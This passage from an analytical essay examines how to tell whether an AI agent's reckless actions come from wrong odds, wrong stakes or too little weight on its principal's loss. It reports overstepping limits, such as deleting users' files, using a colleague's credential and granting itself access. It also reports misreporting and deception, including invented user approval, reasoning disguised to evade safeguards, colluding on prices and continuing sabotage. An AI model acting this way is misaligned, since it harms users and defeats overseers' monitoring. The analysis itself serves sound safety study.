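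Now suppose the strict judge also releases another group, of the same age and race but with different records, and 45% of them fail to appear. A judge with accurate beliefs and consistent preferences would release people below some level of risk and detain people above it. Releasing this group implies a cut-off of at least 45%, but the detentions imply one of at most 40%. No single cut-off fits both decisions, however much the judge dislikes detention and whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. If the exclusion restriction holds, the judge is wrong about who is risky.

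Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 cases. He trained a model to predict each defendant's risk, using the outcomes of defendants released by other judges. He then sorted the defendants into ten risk groups and looked for inconsistent cut-offs. He repeated the test with different assumptions about what could affect the judges' preferences.

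| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction allows for some of the 25 judges failing by chance. Under every version, at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes, treating the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that all of the largest inconsistencies involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk groups, and that the judges passed when the test covered only the middle of the range.

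A failed test could also mean that the exclusion restriction is false. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which the data don't record. If those circumstances made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain the defendant, the judge could appear to be making a mistake while acting on accurate beliefs.

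A similar test could work for an AI agent. Assume that a volume's name affects the agent's estimate of whether it is live, but not how much the agent cares about the company's data. Suppose that, among volumes whose loss would be equally harmful, the agent deletes those with "tmp" in their names, 3% of which are live, but asks about those with long numeric names, 1% of which are live. The agent has ranked the risks wrongly, and no weight on the principal's loss would explain its choices. In a test environment, the testers would know what was on every volume, even those the agent left alone, so they would not need anything like the random assignment of judges. The assumption about names could still be wrong, because training might have taught the agent to avoid anything called "prod", whether or not it expects any harm.

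A more serious limitation for the question of recklessness is that the test detects only agents that rank risks in the wrong order or react to them inconsistently. It misses an agent that puts the odds of harm 20 times too low for *every* volume, because that agent still ranks the risks correctly and has a single consistent cut-off, though in the wrong place. It also misses an agent with accurate beliefs that gives the principal's losses too little weight, since that agent's cut-off is also consistent but misplaced.

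Rambachan's method for measuring the judges' beliefs has the same limitation. It recovers how strongly a judge's beliefs respond to the difference between the groups, but not how high the beliefs are overall. In one of his examples, the true chances of failing to appear are 80% for one group and 20% for another. A judge who believes they are 67% and 33% underreacts to the difference by the same amount as a judge who believes they are 75% and 43%, so the method cannot tell the two judges apart.

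### Whose loss it is

Suppose a tester solves this problem and establishes that an agent has accurate estimates of both the odds and the harm. If the agent still takes the risk, it might be giving too little weight to the principal's loss, or it might take large risks with everything, including its own objective. To tell which explanation is right, the tester needs to compare how the agent handles risks to the principal with how it handles equal risks to its own objective. This comparison is called an own-stake test.

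Let r be the agent's general attitude to risk, which is below 1 if the agent discounts all possible losses. The smallest benefit for which the agent will risk a loss of its own is r × p̂ × L̂. The smallest benefit for which it will risk a loss to the principal is w × r × p̂ × L̂. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves w.

Suppose an action carries a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss. If an agent requires a $1,000 benefit to risk its own objective but only $50 to risk the company's, its weight w on the company's loss is 0.05. If it requires $50 in both cases, w is 1, and the agent is bold, or wrong about the risk in the same way each time. If it requires $200 for its own objective and $50 for the company's, w is 0.25, and the rest of its recklessness has some other source. Comparing the two cases can give the weight even if the agent's estimates of the loss's probability and size, p̂ and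 L̂, are wrong, because they cancel as long as they are equally wrong in both cases.

The tester still has to decide what counts as an equal loss. A language model has no savings, so its own loss might be points in a game or progress on a task, and the tester must choose how many points equal the loss of a $50,000 database. If the tester doubles that number, an agent that requires benefits in proportion to the loss will require twice the benefit before it risks its points, and the estimate of w will fall by half.

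## Experiments that measure beliefs and vary the stakes

A tester can't separate the three errors just by watching an agent choose, but can change the conditions of the choice. In the original example, deleting a volume without asking saves $100 and carries a 2% chance of losing $50,000. The tester can tell the agent the probability or the size of the loss, or make an equal loss fall on the agent's own objective instead of on the company, and see whether it still deletes the volume.

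| What the tester does | Probability error | Stakes error | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| States that 2% of such volumes hold live data | Asks | Deletes | Deletes |
| States that the loss would be $50,000 | Deletes | Asks | Deletes |
| States both figures | Asks | Asks | Deletes |
| Moves the loss to the agent's own objective | Deletes | Depends on the mistake | Asks |

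When the tester moves the loss from the company to the agent's own objective, an agent that wrongly assumes there is a backup will probably assume so whoever owns the data, so it still deletes the volume. An agent that underestimates how much the company values its records may judge the loss to its own objective correctly, in which case it asks before deleting. An agent that gives the company's losses too little weight also asks. To tell these two errors apart, the tester should state how large the loss would be to the company and to the agent's objective before moving it.

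These predictions assume that the agent believes the figures and uses them. An agent that reads "2%" and acts as it did before can't be distinguished from one with the weight error until the experimenter changes the size of the loss. This is a real possibility, since the agents in Zhou and colleagues' office tasks often opened the page that revealed a danger and took the harmful action anyway.

Stating a range of probabilities helps identify the cause. With $50,000 at risk, an agent with no error should stop deleting once the stated probability passes 0.2%, and an agent that gives the company's loss a weight of 0.05 should stop at 4%. An agent that ignores the figures deletes the volume at every probability, and so does an agent that doesn't care about the company at all. Only the second will respond to the same figures when its own objective is at risk.

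An agent may also take any mention of danger as a hint to be careful, which can mislead a tester in the other direction. One control is to keep the wording the same but state a tiny probability, such as 0.01%. The agent will delete the volume if it uses the figure and ask first if it only took the hint.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), each model played a software contractor and received nine consecutive offers, each for a Python programming task. For each offer, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could see all its earlier offers, decisions and results.

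The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models could solve and 193 that none of them could. Each trial had nine tasks, which allowed 2⁹ = 512 different sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Each model saw every sequence once, for a total of 512 trials. Half the offers were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted every offer, or none, would make no money on average. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

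Every model was overconfident and remained so after feedback on its failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence estimates or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. It increased its profit by turning down more of the offers it was less confident about, without getting any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

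In an appendix, the researchers examined whether the models' decisions followed from their stated probabilities. For each level of running profit, from −$8 to $8, they looked for a cut-off probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

A cut-off also says something about what the model values. The rescaling that makes choices ambiguous changes an agent's probabilities, but here the models had stated theirs. If we take those statements at face value, we can work out the utility of each amount of money. A model that maximises expected utility should be indifferent about a contract exactly at its cut-off, t, so if u(m) is the utility of a running profit of m dollars,

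t × u(m + 1) + (1 − t) × u(m − 1) = u(m)

The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the cut-off is 60% when the profit is zero, then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar lowers this model's utility one and a half times as much as winning a dollar raises it. If the cut-off is also 60% at a profit of $1, then 0.6 × u(2) = 1 and u(2) is about 1.67, so the second dollar adds two thirds as much utility as the first.

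By this method, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, meaning it accepted only at better than even odds. Most became less risk-averse after losing more than $2, which faintly resembles how people behave when they are behind. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities the models stated, and that the models did poorly because those probabilities were too high, which would make the mistake a probability error.

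Part of the evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues note that every model's utility rises with its profit, as a rational agent's should. But the formula guarantees this. We can rearrange it to

u(m + 1) − u(m) = [(1 − t)/t] × [u(m) − u(m − 1)]

and (1 − t)/t is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. If one dollar adds utility, so does every other dollar, whatever the model really wants. The evidence that counts is that the models had consistent cut-offs at all. The caution could also have come from the prompt, which told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

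The penalties came out of the model's own profits, and the client lost nothing when a program failed. A model indifferent to its client would therefore have made the same decisions as one that cared a great deal, so the experiment can't detect neglect of a principal, though it can detect a probability error.

In the same paper, ten models worked through longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5, whose confidence fell sharply partway through, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the model or the task.

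### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Barkan and colleagues kept the penalty at $1. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied it from 0.1 to 100 points in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A right answer earned one point and abstaining earned nothing. Under Kalai and colleagues' exam rule, a model that loses λ points for a wrong answer should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The required confidence is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

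The models answered about the same share of questions at every penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should. This failure to adjust was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many fields. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, so it should have abstained on most questions. Only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were right given its stated confidence. Across the ten models in the main results, the figure ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

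Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from −0.52 to −0.17, because the model's stated confidence averaged 89% even though it was often wrong, so the rule still let it answer too many questions. The losses that the rule eliminated came from the models not acting on their stated confidence. The remaining losses came from overconfidence, since a model with accurate confidence would not lose points on average under this rule.

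If a model answers at 51% confidence when a mistake loses 100 points, it behaves as though the penalty were about 1 point. In the decision rule, this has the form of a weight error, but the points came off the model's own score, so it wasn't neglecting anyone else. A more natural explanation is a habit of guessing, learned from the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's true confidence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence. But to justify answering nearly everything at a penalty of 100, the model would have to be more than 99% sure of nearly every answer, including many wrong ones.

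The two experiments' results are compatible if a model's cut-off depends on the kind of task and not on the size of the penalty. Such a model might decline any contract it gives less than a 60% chance of success but answer almost any exam question. With a $1 penalty, its cut-off for contracts is close to the 50% that maximises profit, so it looks rational. Barkan and colleagues could not have detected a fixed cut-off because they never changed the penalty. Offering the same contracts with a $10 penalty would test this explanation, since the cut-off that maximises profit would rise to 91%.

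Other differences may have contributed. The contractors saw a result after every job they took, and their instructions stressed caution. They also had to write down their probability just before deciding, which may have made their decisions more consistent with their probabilities. None of the ten models in Wang and colleagues' main results came from Anthropic, whose Sonnet models were among those that adjusted best to losing money on contracts.

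Newer models can use odds and payoffs when the prompt states both. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure amount almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Four frontier models also became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would give up about 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. In Wang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the model had to supply the probability itself. Models may therefore have trouble using their own uncertainty to make a decision. If so, an agent could correctly judge a deletion to be risky and still go ahead with it, without being indifferent to the loss.

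### What a stated probability measures

All of this assumes that the probability a model states measures what it believes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests that assumption. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would come next. It later saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". If stated confidence is mainly an estimate of whether the answer is right, it should predict correctness about as well as it predicts this later choice.

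Kumaran tested four models on two benchmarks with their reasoning turned off. The models rated their confidence on a ten-step scale, and these ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. Kumaran also looked at the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers as it picked one. These probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did.

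Sincere but inaccurate estimates could also explain the gap, as Kumaran acknowledges. Suppose a model sincerely but badly estimates its chance of being right, and shows every answer it rates above 60%. Its estimates will predict its choices perfectly and correctness poorly, even though they are exactly what it believes. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. This result alone doesn't rule out sincere but inaccurate estimates, because their errors would also affect the choice and would be unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Kumaran's other evidence comes from the models' internal activations.

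If stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit, a tester could easily mistake a weight error for a probability error. An agent that says it is 99% sure a deletion is safe might be reporting how inclined it is to go ahead, in which case correcting its estimate would not change what it does. The contracts experiment may have the same problem, since each model gave its probability and its decision in a single reply, and one inclination could have produced both. A tester can supply the probability instead of measuring it, but then has to find out whether the agent believes the figure.

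Kumaran's models abstained much more readily than Wang and colleagues' did. They withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the benchmark, even though the task didn't penalise mistakes. Abstaining may be easier when a model reviews its finished answer as a separate step. A coding agent usually has no such step between choosing a command and running it, unless its designer adds one.

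### Risking one's own house

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists had to explain why bankers had packaged so many bad mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. The bankers may have seen that house prices were about to fall and carried on because other people would bear the losses, or they may have believed that prices would hold up. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong investigated this by examining what the bankers did with their own homes. Anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least to put off buying a bigger house.

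The study compared mid-level managers in the securitisation business with lawyers and with analysts who covered company shares. On average, the securitisation managers did not sell before the crash or show any special caution, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. The study was in effect an own-stake test, and its results suggest that the managers had believed in the market too.

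The result suggests that the managers held a false belief about house prices, but it doesn't show that they cared about their investors. Someone who thinks a crash is very unlikely has little occasion to show how much they would mind others losing money in one. People's decisions about their own homes are also an imperfect measure of belief, since they buy homes to live in and may stay put even when they are worried about prices.

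Mikaelson and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for AI. They asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, for themselves, for a human or for another AI. For each case, they measured the sure amount at which the model switched away from the gamble. A switch at about 9.5 means the model followed the expected value, and a switch at a lower amount means it was more cautious.

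| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models treated the beneficiaries differently, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction. (The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 but had to leave it out. It refused every request to choose for itself and 69% of requests to choose for a human.)

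These figures can't show whether any model cares less about people than about itself. When a model chooses for a human, both the sure amount and the gamble go to the human. If the model gives the human's tokens a weight of w, that weight multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. A model that cared only slightly about the human would make the same choices as one that cared a great deal, because it would gain nothing for itself by choosing badly.

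The extra caution may not reflect concern either. The researchers told the models to estimate what the human would prefer, and people tend to dislike risk, so a model could have been cautious because it believed the human would want it to be. The tokens were also hypothetical, and every gamble had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat a 2% chance of disaster.

To measure the weight, a test needs a conflict in which the agent's own objective gains from the risk and the principal bears the loss. The contracts experiment could provide one with a small change. The model would still earn $1 for a correct program, but an incorrect program would cost its client $1. If c is the chance of success, a model that simply maximises expected value would accept when

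c > w × (1 − c)

which means that c must exceed w/(1 + w). If the model gives the client's loss full weight, its cut-off is 50%, the same as when the loss is its own. With a weight of 0.25 the cut-off falls to 20%, and with a weight of 0.05 it falls to just under 5%. The model's overconfidence would do less damage to this test, because a fall in the cut-off would show up even if all its probabilities were too high, so long as moving the penalty didn't change them.

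The instructions would need careful wording. Barkan and colleagues told each model that its goal was to maximise profit. A model given that goal might ignore the client's losses because it interpreted the instruction as telling it to, in which case the test would measure obedience.

### Replayed sessions and impossible tasks

AI developers also run tests in more realistic settings than experiments with contracts and tokens, and some begin with actions that models really took. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic searched its coding sessions for cases where a Claude model had done something destructive without proper authorisation, such as deleting files or changing a production database. The testers cut each session just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions. The models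 could read the original files, but another model, Claude Opus 4.7, simulated the results of everything else they did.

Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to do something destructive, and both were more likely to do so than Claude Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused tended to be more serious, such as changes to a shared database instead of local code. Mythos 5 also bypassed safeguards more often. Destructive behaviour was still rare, with Anthropic flagging only 1–2% of sessions.

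Every model starts from the same point in the same session, so better starting evidence can't explain the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Any of the three errors still could. Mythos 5 may think damage is less likely than Opus 4.8 does, expect it to be less severe, or care less about it. Anthropic characterises the difference as overeagerness, which suggests a weight error, but the model that graded the sessions was given only the actions, because the testers had removed the reasoning. Bypassing a safeguard is slightly more informative, since an agent that works around a check usually knows that somebody wanted one there, but the agent may still think that the check is misfiring and that the change is harmless.

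The choice of sessions also affects the results. In an earlier version of the test, published in April 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions. Models tend to do worse when they continue their own past sessions, so the June version averaged over sessions from several models. The test still replays situations where earlier models went wrong, so a new model that is reckless only in new situations could look safer than it is.

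The April system card also describes an artificial test in which a model must finish a difficult job on a production system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. The graders marked a model down for giving up too early as well as for causing damage, so it couldn't pass just by refusing to act. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time. Low rates like these are good evidence that a model avoids causing damage in the situations the test covers, but they don't show whether it does so because it judges the danger well or because it is cautious about everything that looks like production.

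In another test, Anthropic gives a model a task on a computer's graphical interface and secretly makes it impossible, for example by asking the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem, but sometimes it writes the missing email itself and sends it. When asked to tag a nonexistent issue in a software project, Mythos Preview sometimes created the issue first. Anthropic repeats these tasks with system prompts that encourage or discourage such workarounds. Discouraging workarounds reduced them in both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 used slightly more than Mythos Preview under every prompt.

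A model that writes a substitute for a missing email knows that the email was missing, so we can rule out one factual mistake. A prompt that discourages workarounds changes what the model does without adding any facts about emails or how likely harm is, so ignorance of those facts is unlikely to explain the workarounds it prevents. But the prompt does state what the model's principal wants. It would therefore stop a model that wrongly thought the user would be happy with a substitute email (an evaluative stakes error), and also one that had put finishing the task first until someone told it not to (a weight error).

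Workarounds that continue when the prompt discourages them are more informative, because the model can't easily keep believing that the user approves. Either it gives the instruction too little weight or it fails to apply it. Even then, the action may not be reckless, since sending a made-up email might do little harm.

The June system card also includes a test closer to the Opus 5 deletion, in which an agent ran a command that may have done something it didn't expect. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how to use a command-line tool that had not appeared in its training. When it couldn't look up the answer, the model always admitted it didn't know. In another version, the user quoted a subtly wrong example from a teammate, and the model had tools for checking it. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the suggested command and correct itself afterwards, whereas Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation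 first. Mythos 5 may have trusted the teammate's example too much, or it may have expected a failed command to do no harm. Correcting a mistake afterwards works if the command only prints an error, but not if it empties a database.

Anthropic treats such lapses of diligence as possible alignment failures. It concedes that there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it, but argues that ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. This is a reasonable starting assumption about a very capable model, but a weaker explanation of any particular incident, because a model that usually notices a problem can still miss it once.

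Testers could learn much more about causes from the replay test if they edited the sessions before the models continued them. They could add a note to one copy that 2% of such volumes hold live data, a note to another that losing the data would cost $50,000, and both notes to a third. A model that still deleted the volume after reading both notes, but stopped when its own task was at risk, would show the pattern expected from the weight error.

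The model would also have to believe that the session was real. In pre-release testing, the UK AI Security Institute showed Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and the model picked out the real one 84% of the time. If a model recognises a simulation, a note about a $50,000 loss may give it no reason to be careful.

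## What stated reasoning and internal activations add

An investigator can rarely rerun a real incident with extra notes in the file, but usually has the transcript, which contains the agent's commands and messages and often the reasoning it wrote between them. A developer with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes and generates text.

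Reasoning the agent wrote before acting is the best of this evidence, because the agent didn't yet know the outcome. It can include inputs to the decision rule, such as what the agent thought it was deleting and how bad a mistake would be. Concealment ranks second, because an agent that hides an action presumably expects someone to object, but it doesn't show how much harm the agent expected. Activations during the act may reveal something the agent never wrote down, but the tools that translate them into words make mistakes. Explanations written afterwards are the weakest evidence.

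### An apology after the damage

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old constitutional law notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, an article in Tom's Hardware, quotes Claude's apology in its headline: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Baude later recovered the files from Dropbox.

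"Carelessness" could describe any of the three errors, and Claude would probably have apologised whichever one it had made. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a weight error. If agents with that error apologise 90% of the time and other agents 95%, the apology lowers the estimate only to 19%.

By comparison, an agent might write a note before the deletion that admits the professor may lose everything but puts the task first. If 10% of agents with a weight error would write such a note, and only 0.1% of other agents would, the note would raise the probability of a weight error from the same 20% to 96%.

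A model can also explain its actions without remembering its reasons. It can read back through its own commands and write a plausible account of them, much as an outsider could. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes, in Polish, Claude's first message to Baude, which described the deletion as accidental. Nothing in the message supports that claim about the cause.

The timing of that message is more informative than its wording. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude admitted the deletion before Baude had noticed it, and asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. This suggests that Claude did not want to hide the damage, but an agent that overvalued its task could be just as open about what it had done.

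An explanation given after the action is more useful if it points to something an investigator can check. Antipov describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in under two minutes. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them while clearing up. It then told the developer that it had broken something. Anyone who inspects such folders can see where they lead, so a mistake about what the command would delete is a good explanation whether or not the agent apologised. But the folders can't show whether the agent had doubts before it ran the command.

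### Doubts before the act

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a transcript in which Mythos 5 did have doubts. The transcript is from an automated audit, where one model sets up situations to see how another behaves. Mythos 5 had to open a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, but the usual tool was unavailable because of security concerns. It found another employee's credential and noted that using it would put the pull request under that person's name. It called this "ethically questionable" but reasoned that such credentials were available in its environment. It asked itself "Should I be doing this?", observed that the credential had the necessary access, and went ahead.

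Mythos 5 knew whose credential it was and what using it would do, so ignorance of those facts can't explain the action. In its second doubt, it asked whether it *should* use the credential and answered that the credential would work, which suggests that finishing the task mattered more to it than the objection. But it may have thought the harm was trivial, since a colleague can close a misattributed pull request in seconds, or it may have assumed that having access meant having permission. The published reasoning contains no estimate of the harm, so it doesn't rule out either possibility.

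A habit from training could produce a similar transcript. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some of the model's computer-use training environments had rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that the behaviour spread. An audit found that about half of these environments either encouraged some form of cheating or left openings for it. A model with this history might use a credential without weighing anything and add reasons as it went along.

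In other cases, the written reasoning points towards an honest mistake. During a capability test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit files it needed for its task, and it arranged to give itself access. It first considered whether a human reviewer would find this "appropriate or alarming" and concluded that a reasonable operator would prefer a safe, transparent workaround to a failed task. It also checked that the change would affect nothing else. If the operator would have objected, the reasoning suggests an evaluative stakes error.

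Other reasoning from Anthropic's internal use is harder to take at face value. A user asked Mythos 5 to publish one document. When a safeguard stopped it from overwriting a different file, the model reasoned that the request also covered the overwrite, only "less explicitly". The user had not authorised it. In another session, the model invented a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Someone who read only the reasoning after the invented message might think the model had clear permission. Anthropic's monitoring found each kind of behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 responses.

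The absence of doubt in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence, because a model doesn't write down everything that affects its choices. Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to follow than earlier models' reasoning. Mythos 5.1 controls what appears in its reasoning more reliably, and it is better at evading monitors when testers give it a covert side task. As models gain this control, investigators will have less reason to take a lack of stated doubt as a sign that the model had none.

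### From knowing the rule to not caring

An agent may know that an action is forbidden and still think that it would do almost no harm. A transcript showing that the agent knew the rule is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent didn't care.

Suppose the company in the running example forbids agents to delete volumes without permission, and considers each breach as bad as a $20 loss even if no data is lost. An agent gives the company's interests full weight, and its only error is to put the chance of live data at 0.1%. It calculates the expected cost of deleting the volume as 0.001 × $50,000 + $20 = $70, which is less than the $100 benefit. It therefore deletes the volume, knowing that this breaks the rule.

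But the rule is evidence about the danger. The company probably wrote it because a deletion had gone wrong or somebody feared that one would. If reading the rule led the agent to double its estimate to 0.2%, the cost would rise to $120 and the agent would ask. So if the agent knowingly breaks the rule, there is some reason to suspect a weight error, especially if it never considers why the rule exists. That suspicion is much stronger if the agent also writes that the harm could be serious.

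Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Claude Fable 5 run vending machines. In the competitive version, it instructed each agent to make more profit than its rivals and warned that only the most profitable would continue operating after a year. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in its matches against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even allowing for this, its rate of collusion was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

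Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it anyway, calling it "market stabilization". It also noted that it could reasonably skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. If nobody real can lose anything, L̂ and the expected harm are both zero, whatever weight the agent gives to other people. Fable 5 was right that the customers were simulated, so it made no error about harm.

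Two details suggest that this doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The words "even in a simulation" mean that Fable 5 thought price-fixing was wrong whether or not anyone got hurt. And if the lack of real victims had been enough to justify price-fixing, it should also have justified insurance fraud, which Fable 5 refused to commit even under pressure. Fable 5 may have seen collusion, but not fraud, as a legitimate move in a competitive game, or it may have let the goal of profit override its objection to collusion but not its objection to fraud.

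The case provides little evidence about how Fable 5 treats its principal, because the operator had asked for profit and price-fixing would hurt customers. But it does show that an agent can use the belief that a situation isn't real as a reason to break a rule it accepts. An agent that did this after mistaking a live system for a simulation would cause real damage.

### What concealment shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception, which is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

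Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

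Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

These numbers can't measure how often reckless acts are deliberate, because METR included only incidents it considered deliberate. Even a very damaging accidental deletion doesn't belong in the catalogue. The selection was also uneven. METR took 18 cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from a much larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR warns that many public accounts contain very little information,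 which makes those incidents harder to grade.

Neither scale measures how much harm the agent expected. An agent that hides what it did probably believes someone would object, which makes it hard to argue that it thought it had permission, but it may still have thought the action harmless. For example, a coding agent might hide a shortcut from a grader because it expects to lose marks, while believing the program works. Hiding the shortcut would be a fault in itself, since it stops the user from checking, but it wouldn't show that the agent had judged the risk correctly and accepted it.

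Investigators also have to establish whether the agent was hiding something. When Mythos 5 gave itself access to the files in the capability test, it used a script that would delete itself after running. The model labelled the script clearly, described it as self-removing when it created it, and told the user about it in its final message. An investigator who saw only that the script had disappeared could easily mistake this for an attempt to cover its tracks. It is similarly unclear whether the agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments were hiding the unsafe acts they left out of their reports.

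In one case, agents deliberately disguised their reasoning because of a false belief. A faulty setup put several copies of Mythos 5 in the same workspace, where they were supposed to solve mathematics problems. The copies began shutting down one another's processes to free up shared resources, and some disguised their own processes to protect them. Some also disguised the wording of their reasoning because they wrongly thought an automated safeguard was reading it and shutting them down for using certain words.

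Comparing an agent's reasoning with its messages can expose concealment that the messages alone would not. The UK AI Security Institute gave models records in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When the record included reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning didn't match its output in 69% of its continuations. The testers had written the beginning of the sabotage, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 would start it unprompted, and the Institute found no such behaviour in its tests without such a record.

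### Translating activations into words

An agent's activations may retain some trace of its reasons even if it leaves them out of its stated reasoning and messages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for turning activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, then reconstructing the activations from those descriptions. If the reconstruction closely matches the original, the description must have contained a good deal of information about it.

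A natural language autoencoder, as described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, has two parts. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the original activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two together on many activations and reward them when the reconstruction is close to the original. The descriptions are poor at first but become more informative as training continues.

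Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly check whether a description is true. A description could contain enough information to rebuild most of the activation and still include an invented detail. The verbaliser also starts from guesses written by Claude, so it may learn to produce whatever sounds plausible. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test in which the starting guesses are deliberately implausible. If the finished verbaliser still gave sensible descriptions, they would have to come from the activations rather than the guesses.

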